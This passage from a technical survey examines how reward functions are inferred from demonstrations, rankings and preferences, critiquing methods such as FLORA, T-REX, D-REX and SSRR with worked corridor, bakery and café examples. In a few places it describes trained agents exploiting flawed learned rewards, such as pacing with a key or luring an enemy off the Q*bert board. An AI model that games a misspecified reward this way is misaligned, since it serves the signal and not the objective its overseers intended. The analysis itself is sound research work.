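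In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) list retreats as a limitation of FLORA, their system for learning a potential from five demonstrations. A language model writes a short program that computes the potential from the tracked motion of objects, and an optimiser tunes the program's constants. FLORA also gives a bonus each time the potential reaches a new milestone, and keeps that milestone on record if the potential later falls. In their example, a peg jams on its way into a hole, and the robot has to pull it partly out before trying a better angle. The shaping reward is negative while the robot does this, and the milestone bonuses don't make up for it, so Xu and colleagues say that the combined signal "discourages optimal recovery strategies".

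This contradicts their own theorem, if "discourages" means that the best policy changes. They prove that any policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal for the original task. Suppose the potential is the peg's depth, and the peg jams at 0.6, is pulled back to 0.2 and then goes all the way in to 1. Ignoring discounting, the robot loses 0.4 and then gains 0.8. A robot that left the peg jammed would gain nothing and would also miss the reward for finishing.

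The remaining objection is that learning could be slow, because a robot that is still exploring incurs the penalty before it has seen the gain. This did not stop FLORA's robot from learning to insert a peg. After 20 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials, compared with 5 for a robot using ReWiND's reward and none for a robot rewarded only for success. However, the result doesn't show how often the peg jammed.

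FLORA assumes steady progress earlier, when it chooses a potential. It scores candidate programs partly on how well the potential correlates with time and how often the shaping reward is at least zero. With smooth demonstrations, this favours something like depth. A potential that also accounted for jams could rate a free peg at depth 0.2 above a jammed one at depth 0.6, so that pulling the jammed peg out would count as progress. The jam plays the same role as the key in the corridor, with the added difficulty that five smooth demonstrations would never show a jam.

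### When a retreat does cost something

The potentials cancel only if the robot takes the whole attempt into account. Suppose a planner in cell 2 looks four steps ahead, with the cell number as potential and a reward of −1 per step. Walking to the locked door totals −4 + 4 = 0, while fetching the key and coming back totals −4, so the planner prefers the locked door. Without the shaping, both options would total −4 and it would have no preference. A planner that looks ten steps ahead fetches the key with or without the shaping.

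Discounting does no harm if the formula includes γ and the potential counts as zero once the task is over. But γ is easy to leave out, because the reward is then simply the change in progress. In the table, γ is 0.9, the potential is the cell number, opening the door earns a prize of 1, and there are no step costs. The last row omits γ and leaves the potential of the opened door at 6.

| Reward | Fetch the key and open the door | Walk to the locked door and pace there forever |
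|---|---|---|
| Prize only | 0.48 | 0 |
| Prize plus γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*) | −1.52 | −2.00 |
| Prize plus φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*) | 2.37 | 3.09 |

Correct shaping lowers both totals by 2, so the difference between them stays the same. Without γ in the shaping term, a robot that walks towards the door makes its gains early, when they are discounted least, and any later losses are discounted more. A robot that fetches the key first takes its losses early and makes its gains later, and its prize is too small to compensate.

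Leaving a nonzero potential at the end of an attempt can do similar damage even when γ is included. If trying the locked door ended the attempt with the potential still at 6, the robot would total 1.94 for failing after four steps and 1.06 for succeeding after eight. FLORA's milestones come close to this problem. Xu and colleagues introduced them because an attempt that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment has nearly the same shaped return as one that never grasps it. The milestones can separate those two returns only through the potential left at the end, which must be zero for the guarantee to hold in a task that ends.

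Weighted imitation weights each action by its own gain instead of adding the gains up, so losses and gains cannot cancel. With the cell number as the progress score, the two steps towards the key have negative gains, so Chen and colleagues' rule would give them no weight. Every other action on the direct path is a step to the right. A robot trained on these remaining actions would therefore walk right from every cell and end up at the locked door, even though the demonstration was perfect. Measuring gains over five steps instead of one would help, because the demonstrator is one cell further right five steps after starting. But the first step would still count for less than a step that begins five in a row towards the door, which would gain five cells.

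### Judging part of a demonstration

People face the same problem when they compare short clips of behaviour, and many reward models learn from such comparisons. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with lower regret. When actions have predictable outcomes, the regret of a clip σ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_L$ is

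$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^{*}(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t} r_t+V^{*}(s_L)\Big),$$

where $V^{*}$ is the value of a state under the best possible behaviour. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was optimal. In both models, the probability of preferring one clip is the logistic function of the difference in partial return or regret.

An investment shows the difference. Suppose a baker has four days and can earn 1 a day selling from a stall. Building an oven takes a day and costs 3, but the baker then earns 4 a day. The best plan is to build on the first day, which earns −3 + 12 = 9 in total. If the baker sells on the first day instead, they earn 1 and can make at most 5 over the remaining three days, so selling has a regret of 9 − (1 + 5) = 3. The next table compares a baker who builds at once with one who only ever sells, for clips that start on day one.

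| Days shown | Partial return, builder | Partial return, seller | Chance of preferring the builder (partial return) | Chance of preferring the builder (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 88% | 99% |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 99% | 99% |

The partial-return model gets the comparison right only once the clip is long enough to show the oven paying off. Looking for rising value would also identify the investment, since building the oven raises the value from 9 to 12, but it would fail during baking, when the value falls by 4 each day. Regret handles both phases because it adds the money earned to the change in value.

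Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people playing a delivery game, in which a van drives across a grid, pays for each cell it crosses and earns 50 at its destination. They taught the participants the rules, expressed the rewards in dollars and excluded anyone who scored poorly on a test of understanding. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. This advantage is modest, and both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

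Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation improved more. This is more direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip. Rewards learned using regret also produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned using partial return when there were only about 20 to 90 preferences. With several hundred preferences, both always succeeded.

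Even so, these participants knew the objective and had practised the game. The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, but someone who had never seen an oven could hardly tell that building one was a good idea. *SP3O* (2026) aims for weaker assumptions with a preference model between partial return and regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses another model, which adds the value of the final state to the partial return without subtracting the value of the starting state.

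That subtraction matters when clips start in different situations. Suppose two bakers each have three days left. One already has an oven and takes a day off, while the other has no oven and builds one. Both can still make 8, but the idle baker has earned 0 so far and the builder has paid 3. If we add the final value to what each has earned, the idle baker scores higher, by 8 to 5. If we use regret, the builder ranks higher, because building was the best option available, while the idle baker wasted 4.

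Outcomes can also mislead when a sacrifice depends on luck. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe 0 and an even gamble that either wins a prize or loses 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an observer who ranks clips strictly by partial return puts winning first, the safe option second and losing last, so one cannot tell from the rankings whether the gamble was wise. For actions with random outcomes, Knox and colleagues compute regret from the action's expected result, so a good gamble has zero regret whether it wins or loses.

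If people favour the clip of the oven being built because they judge by regret, a model that assumes they judge by partial return will wrongly infer that building ovens is more rewarding than selling bread. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyses this error, in which a measure of how good each decision was is treated as the reward. The practice persists partly because it is convenient. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that learning a reward is simpler with partial return, and that a lot of research already builds on it.

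Some recent work avoids the assumption. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences between whole trajectories, because labels based on the partial return of short clips do not match human judgements. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language model reasoning and argues that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining where it is likely to lead, so rewards that count only what the solution has achieved so far cannot capture their judgement.

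### Recordings that stop too soon

A method that plans ahead can still misinterpret a sacrifice if the recording doesn't include the payoff. Steinhardt and Evans pointed out in 2017 that short snapshots of many individuals are the most plentiful data about people, while long records of one person are rare. In one-day clips of many bakers, for example, some build and others sell. The clips alone do not show whether the builders enjoy building or all the bakers are at different stages of the same plan.

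Longer records can have systematic gaps. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student whose online reading for a course is recorded on most days, while the exam and internship that follow leave few records. Someone who saw only the reading could easily conclude that the student reads for pleasure.

Even a complete record may not correct the error if the observer selects a model by how well it predicts actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the plan works and misses two days, it does worse than the model that got the objective wrong. They acknowledge that the details of how someone works may reveal the goal and so give the better model an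 advantage, but they reply that such advantages sometimes fail to appear. For example, models that treated sentences as plain sequences of words had predicted text better than models that used grammatical structure.

An observer can also go wrong by assuming that the demonstrator gives too little weight to later rewards. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many IRL algorithms take the demonstrator's discount factor, or equivalently their time horizon, as known. Suppose the observer assumes that the baker halves the weight of each successive day. Building at once is then worth −3 + 4 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.5, while selling every day is worth 1.875. To explain why a patient baker built an oven, the observer would have to wrongly infer that the baker enjoyed building it enough to add at least about 1.4 to its value.

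### Demonstrators who teach

People also give up efficiency on purpose when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked participants to cross a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per visit, and they knew which were which. Half the participants only did the task. The others also learned that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

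The participants who were teaching took roundabout routes through several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were only doing the task. Both groups earned the same number of points because detours over safe tiles lost no points.

A standard IRL algorithm learned the true rewards more accurately from the teaching demonstrations, although nobody had designed it for them. If orange tiles were dangerous, the demonstrator would lose 2 points on each crossing, so someone who loops back to cross orange three times gives strong evidence that it is safe. A progress model trained on time labels would instead learn to score those loops as progress towards the goal.

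In *Communication in Action*, a fuller account of this research, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the demonstrations to human observers. The odds of judging a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high after a teaching demonstration. Telling observers that the demonstrator meant to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. In another experiment, the researchers deducted a point for every step, so detours lowered the demonstrator's score. Of the models they compared, only a model in which demonstrators plan around an observer's beliefs predicted how people behaved.

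Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is riskier for a machine to assume that its demonstrators are teaching than to assume that they are just doing the task. They call an observer literal if it assumes that people are just doing the task, and pedagogic if it assumes that they are teaching a literal observer. They prove that a literal observer watching a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic observer watching someone who isn't teaching. A literal observer does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because teaching improves on ordinary behaviour from that observer's point of view. And the literal observer is the best possible one for a non-teacher, so a pedagogic observer can't do better.

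When Milli and Dragan reanalysed the 2016 demonstrations, the literal observer did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people varied, and the teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. But in simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic observer's accuracy fell only to 90%. That drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

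The proof depends on the teacher's behaviour helping a literal observer, and that can fail when the lesson is about how the world works. Someone who knows about the key might first walk to the corridor's door and rattle the handle to show that it is locked, and only then go back. The recording would show the same 16 steps as before, but the demonstrator would now be taking them to teach. A literal observer who already knew that the door was locked would learn nothing and would again infer that the demonstrator likes visiting the door.

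## Can ranking demonstrations recover the objective of a poor demonstrator?

Ranking demonstrations often lets a machine do better than a poor demonstrator. It is less clear how often this recovers the objective, because a machine can beat a weak demonstrator with a reward only loosely related to the true one. The attempts must be ordered from worst to best, and one of the easiest ways to do this is to assume that later attempts are better.

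### Explaining a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation. It starts with a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each situation *s*, and the sum of these rewards is the demonstration's score. The network learns from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which the probability that demonstration $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ is

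$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all ranked pairs. If two demonstrations score 3 and 1, the model gives the first an 88% chance of being better. The loss for that pair is 0.13 if the first is ranked higher and 2.13 if it is ranked lower. A reward of zero everywhere, which ordinary IRL struggles to exclude, has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so any reward that fits the ranking well has a lower total loss.

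Twelve demonstrations provide only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images. T-REX therefore cuts short segments of equal length from two demonstrations and labels the segment from the higher-ranked one as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because the higher-ranked demonstration can still contain bad moments. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a new policy to maximise the reward the network has learned. T-REX needs neither the demonstrator's actions nor a simulator until that last step.

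Ranking demonstrations can lead to better behaviour than the demonstrator's. Suppose someone forgets the key to the corridor's door on every attempt but pauses less each time, taking 24, 20 and 16 steps. If the reward subtracts *c* for each step, any positive *c* reproduces the ranking. The best behaviour under that reward is the 8-step path, which nobody demonstrated. Abbeel and Ng's method of matching totals would have reproduced the average of 20 steps. Maximum entropy IRL could also find the step penalty, provided the features left out the locked door.

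The ranking does not correct the error that all three attempts share. A bonus for visiting the locked door without the key would add the same amount to all three totals and cancel out when they are compared, so the ranking is consistent even with a bonus large enough to make the detour worthwhile. Adding a better attempt that skips the door would help. With a step cost of 1, ranking a 10-step attempt above the 16-step attempt limits the bonus to less than 6, which is too little to justify the detour.

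When the network is trained on segments of equal length, a constant step cost cancels out because both segments contain the same number of steps. The network has to learn to reward something else that appears more often in better attempts. The demonstrator holds the key for 6 of the 8 steps on the direct path and 6 of the 16 on the mistaken path, so the network could learn to reward holding the key. A robot that received this reward at every step would collect the most by walking around with the key and never opening the door.

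Labelling segments by the rank of the whole demonstration helps when the demonstrator gives up short-term gain for a later benefit. If the baker who builds an oven ranks above the one who only sells, a day spent building counts as better than a day of selling, although it earned less. The learned reward then partly measures how promising a situation is, much as the regret-based judgements of clips do.

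### A rule that favours later moments

The loss does not assume steady progress, but for seven of the eight Atari games tested, Brown and colleagues added a sampling rule that does. Under this rule, the segment from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the segment from the worse one. They found that this worked better than sampling freely, and suggest that this is because it avoids comparing a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one, and because it encourages rewards that are "monotonically increasing as progress is made in the game".

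The rule can have a large effect. Suppose two recordings are equally long, the worse one's segment starts at a random point, and the better one's starts at a random point from there onwards. On average, the worse segment starts halfway through and the better one three quarters of the way through. Because the better segment never starts earlier, a reward equal to elapsed time would order every pair correctly, apart from ties, even if someone had shuffled the ranking beforehand.

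The network sees four frames at a time and isn't told how much time has passed, but in many games the screen shows how far the player has advanced. In Space Invaders, the learned reward was lowest at the start, when all the aliens were alive, and highest when they were all gone, a state that appeared in no demonstration. In Breakout, it was highest when many bricks were missing. The games award points for destroying aliens and bricks, not for an empty screen, so rewarding an empty screen repeats the mistake of the observer who thought the fruit picker wanted a bare tree. The mistake does little harm here because a player has to score to clear the screen. It could do more harm in a game where a good player must return to a place that looks like the beginning.

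### What T-REX achieved in games

Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the network so that it couldn't use them to infer the ranking. T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games.

Beating the best demonstration is a weaker test than it seems. T-REX rescales the learned rewards to between 0 and 1 before training the player, so surviving longer always earns more. The same group's next paper, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, includes a useful control, an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step. The table combines both papers' results.

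| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Constant reward for surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

The constant reward contains no information about the demonstrations, but an agent trained on it would have beaten the best demonstration in five of the seven games where the comparison is possible, two of them narrowly. It also beat T-REX in Beam Rider. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that T-REX learned something about the objective, because a player can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing.

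Brown and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward predicted the true scores of play that was much better than the demonstrations. Its predictions were good in five games and worse in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear win or loss, a failure much like that of the robot that paces about with the key. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the objective poorly, but the agent still got a huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

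T-REX scored 0 on Hero. When trained on recordings of novice human players, it beat the best of them at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it scored only 551 at Ms Pacman, against the best player's 1,360, and 0 at Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,600. Brown and colleagues point out that the games it failed at all involve navigating a maze and balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. The sampling rule may contribute, since players in a maze often have to turn back, but no experiment isolates its effect in these games.

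### Ranking a learner's attempts by time

All these experiments relied on true scores. To avoid needing them, Brown and colleagues watched an agent learn to make simulated robots run and ranked its attempts from earliest to latest. They tested sets of demonstrations of different quality for three robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The figures are distances travelled.

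| Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranking by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, poorest | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, middle | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, best | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, poorest | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, middle | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, best | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, poorer | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, better | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

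Ranking by time beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, and beat the true ranking in four. The failure on Ant is only weak evidence against the method, because the true ranking failed there too. According to the paper's text, ranking by time beat both rival imitation methods everywhere except on the better Ant demonstrations. But the paper's table shows another exception with the best Hopper demonstrations, where generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell it from the demonstrator, reached 12.6.

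These results are encouraging for a ranking that takes no effort to produce. But the learner was an algorithm that adjusted its policy in small steps, using a reward it could observe. A person who tries a new technique, gets tired or relapses into an old habit may improve much less evenly.

### How many wrong pairs are too many?

Brown and colleagues tested how well T-REX tolerates ranking errors by starting with the poorest Hopper demonstrations in their true order and repeatedly swapping random neighbours. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

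Suppose the first nine of ten attempts improve steadily and the tenth is a relapse, better than only four of them. Ranking by time places the tenth above five better attempts, which misorders 5 of the 45 pairs, or 11%. If the tenth attempt is the worst of all, 9 pairs are misordered, or 20%. In general, when the last of *n* attempts is the worst and the others improve steadily, the share of misordered pairs is 2/*n*, so keeping it below 15% takes at least 14 attempts.

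However, the tolerance for random swaps may not carry over to relapses, because the errors in a relapse all rank the same mistake too highly. Suppose the first nine attempts at the corridor take 24, 22, 20 and so on, down to 8 steps, with fewer pauses each time. On the tenth, the person forgets the key, visits the locked door and takes 17 steps. Ranking later attempts higher then gets five pairs wrong, which is within the tolerance. But a reward that subtracts 1 per step and adds a bonus above 9 for visiting the locked door reproduces all 45 comparisons, including the wrong ones. A robot trained on that reward would visit the door first and take 16 steps, twice as many as the person needed on the ninth attempt.

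A ranking of ten attempts that never visit the door and take 26, 24 and so on down to 8 steps can also have 5 of its 45 pairs wrong, if five separate pairs of neighbours are swapped. But each error then involves a difference of only two steps, and the other 40 pairs all favour the shorter attempt. The fitted step penalty would be lower but still positive, and any positive penalty leads to the 8-step path. Random swaps mostly reorder attempts that were nearly equal, whereas a relapse ranks a clearly worse attempt above clearly better ones, so the fitted objective rewards whatever was distinctive about it.

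Repeated relapses can exceed the limit even when the learner is improving in the long run. One example is the learner who forgets the key on attempts 1, 4, 9 and so on, and otherwise follows the direct path. Among the first ten attempts, 21 pairs differ in quality, and ranking by time puts 8 of them (38%) in the wrong order. It also ranks one attempt above the other in the remaining 24 pairs, where both are equally good. As the attempts continue, the share of unequal pairs in the wrong order falls only to about a third, although the average regret shrinks towards zero.

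Human judges' errors may also follow a pattern. Brown and colleagues showed pairs of Atari demonstrations to crowd workers, took the majority vote of six and dropped undecided pairs. Depending on the game, 59% to 88% of the remaining labels were correct. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Beam Rider, with 37% of the labels wrong, it scored slightly higher than with a perfect ranking, which fits the suspicion that the ranking matters little there. In Enduro, where survival alone earns nothing, 41% of the labels were wrong and the score fell from 587 to almost zero.

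### Making worse demonstrations on purpose

Brown and colleagues' D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) ranks by noise instead of time. It first trains a policy to copy the unranked demonstrations. It then runs this copy many times, varying the fraction of actions replaced with random ones, and ranks the noisiest runs lowest. T-REX then infers a reward function from this ranking. The method assumes that a noisier copy performs worse, which held closely on average in tests with two simulated robots and seven Atari games.

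Their paper also gives a condition that guarantees a result better than the demonstrator's average. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, plus some error:

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_{\Phi}+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_{\infty}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the best achievable return and the demonstrations' average return. On the right side, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature totals of the best policy and the learned one, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 requires a gap of more than 2. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat because the gap is larger, but checking the condition requires knowing the true reward.

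D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. It still partly assumed steady progress, since on Atari it kept the rule about which segment may start earlier. Some agents sat at the start screen collecting tiny rewards, so Brown and colleagues added four recordings of doing nothing and ranked them last. They acknowledge that in very risky situations doing nothing may be the best choice.

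Noise sometimes improves performance. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor walks to the locked door and stays there. A perfect copy never finishes, while a noisy one sometimes wanders back to the key, so D-REX would rank the attempts in the wrong order. D-REX excludes this case by assuming that the demonstrator is better than random. A milder version still occurred in the games, where noiseless copies often got stuck, for example by failing to launch a new ball in Breakout. The D-REX paper therefore sets the lowest noise level to 2% instead of zero.

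Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. They prove that with three runs, minimizing its loss puts the middle run's total reward halfway between the other two. Runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise would therefore get the same total rewards as runs with 0%, 50% and 100%. A network may not reach these ideal totals, because it has to give the same score to a situation that appears in more than one run.

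In ten simulated environments, Chen and colleagues found that performance followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased. A sigmoid with four adjustable parameters fitted the measurements with an average R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 for the relationship they attribute to D-REX. However, having four free parameters makes a good fit easier, and Chen and colleagues added the noise to well-trained policies, while D-REX would add it to copies of poor demonstrators.

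Their own method, SSRR (self-supervised reward regression), uses the curve. It first learns a reward and policy with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with this first reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores. It then trains a final reward whose total for each run matches the curve. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise during the first stage so that the first reward scores noisy behaviour more reliably.

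The paper's results allow a comparison of the two ways of fitting a reward on the same noisy runs. The figures are correlations between the learned reward and the true one:

| Source of the noisy runs | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Copying the demonstrator | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
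| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The first row is the original D-REX, and the last is the full version of SSRR. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues instead report correlations of 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621 for D-REX. The 0.854 looks like a misprint, and the 0.797 belongs to D-REX with runs from AIRL. The abstract's figure of about 0.75 for earlier work matches the average of these three numbers, but the first row averages 0.48.

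The correction widens the gap between the two complete methods, but the curve explains only part of that gap. On Hopper, both methods failed with runs from a copy of the demonstrator and did well with runs from AIRL, so the source of the runs mattered far more than how the reward was fitted. The strongest evidence for the curve comes from Ant, where SSRR reached 0.970 and D-REX reached 0.199 on the same runs.

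With SSRR, a real robot arm also learned a topspin table tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. Its successful returns were on average 32% faster than the demonstrator's, although a quarter of its strokes failed.

### Where ranking methods stand now

Video game studios have a lot of recorded play by people of very different skill, but usually no formula for good play. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) therefore combine T-REX with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on stored data without further practice. They rank some of the recordings, learn a reward from them, use it to label the whole dataset and then train the policy. TROFI lets segments start anywhere, so it doesn't use the rule that favours later moments.

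In the reported experiments, TROFI slightly outperformed training with the true reward on twelve datasets of simulated robots, averaging 84.8 compared with 82.7, where about 100 is expert level. The 84.8 uses whichever share of ranked recordings worked best on each dataset. With the same share for every dataset, the average was between 80.0 and 82.3, just below the true reward. Ranking only 5% of the recordings, which meant just ten in one Hopper dataset, gave an average of 80.3. Copying the recorded behaviour averaged 48.6.

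This is still a strong result for a reward learned from rankings. On some datasets TROFI did outperform the true reward, which Sestini and colleagues attribute to the learned reward making future returns easier for the algorithm to estimate. When they rescaled the true reward on one of these datasets to resemble the learned one, results with the true reward improved too. Outperforming the true reward in this way is therefore not evidence that the ranking captured the objective better.

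All the rankings came from true scores, so the experiments don't show how TROFI would do with human judgements. As a substitute, Sestini and colleagues randomly swapped the positions of 20% of the ranked recordings. The score fell from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in a 3D game. The game is a weak test, because plain copying also scored 33.8 and a constant reward scored 33.1. Random swaps also don't test the main danger of ranking by time, that one relapse produces many related errors.

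Even a ranking without errors can lead to the wrong reward. Kim and colleagues prove this with an example that has three possible actions, of which only the first is worth anything. One demonstrator always takes the first action, and another always takes the third. Two others almost always take the second and occasionally the first. The observer learns, correctly, that each of the other three demonstrators is better than the one who takes the third action. If the rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, minimizing the T-REX loss assigns all the reward to the worthless second action, because two comparisons favour it and only one favours the first.

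The example depends on which comparisons are missing. If the two mixed demonstrators take the first action 2% of the time, and the observer also learns that the best demonstrator beats both of them, the same loss gives all the reward to the first action. T-REX normally uses every pair in a ranking, which protects it here, but less so when people compare only some demonstrations or can't decide between the best ones.

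Researchers still use and adapt the method. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses T-REX to learn a reward from ranked records of AI agents at work. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of comparisons. On simulated robots, its method matched or outperformed earlier ones based on ratings or preferences. Ratings suit the learner with the square-number relapses because equally good attempts can get the same rating.

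Most of these methods rank demonstrations by scores, ratings or human comparisons rather than purely by time. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) uses time to select demonstrations, but not to rank them. In its experiments, a program takes as many of the latest attempts by several trained agents as it needs, then ranks them by their true reward. A late attempt that is worse than earlier ones therefore takes up a place in the data but doesn't reverse any comparisons.

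Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to do without a ranking in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They know who produced each recording but not how skilled anyone is, and they treat each person's behaviour as a different mixture of good and bad actions. Differences between people can separate the two kinds of action but don't reveal which kind is good, so the method needs an expert to judge at least one action. A ranking would already provide this information, and so would the assumption that people improve with practice, if it holds for the people in the data.

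## What can be inferred from a demonstrator who is exploring or still learning?

An observer can sometimes infer more from someone who is still learning than from an expert, but this takes a fairly accurate model of how that person learns. T-REX can rank attempts by time, which uses only their order. Other methods also use what the learner changed from one attempt to the next, and when.

Suppose someone new to a town tries three cafés ten times each and then always goes to the one they liked best. After 100 visits, the counts are 80, 10 and 10. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with fixed preferences and α = 1 infers that the favourite is better than the others by ln 8, or about 2.1. After 1,000 visits, the counts are 980, 10 and 10, and the inferred gap grows to 4.6, although neither the cafés nor the person's tastes have changed. The observer also concludes, without evidence, that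 the two rejected cafés are equally good.

An expert who had always gone to their favourite café would have shown only that it was the best. But if the newcomer had dropped one café after 3 visits and another after 30, the observer could reasonably guess that the first was much worse than the second. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that this idea dates from the start of IRL. When Russell introduced the problem to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

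### Reading the reward from a change in behaviour

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the demonstrator's policy keeps improving, and that each improvement follows a particular rule called soft policy improvement. The learner values randomness a little for its own sake, so the objective is the return plus a bonus of α times the entropy of each choice. Let $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ be the total, including later bonuses, from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the old policy π₁. The new policy is

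$$\pi_2(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)},$$

where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

To recover the reward, the observer runs this backwards. Taking logarithms shows that $\alpha\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)$ equals $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ apart from an amount that depends only on the state. Removing the part of *Q* that comes from later steps leaves

$$\bar r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)\big].$$

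The KL divergence in the second term measures how much the learner's choices changed in the next state *s*′. The resulting reward differs from the true reward only by potential-based shaping, so both have the same best policy.

For example, someone outside a bakery can go home, which is worth 0, or go in and buy either a good bun worth 2 or a stale one worth 0. At first they choose at random, both at the door and at the counter. With α = 1 and no discounting, one soft improvement raises the probability of going in to 84% and of then choosing the good bun to 88%. The observer sees only these probabilities.

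| Choice | True total | Recovered from both policies | Recovered from the new policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | 0 | −1.86 | −1.86 |
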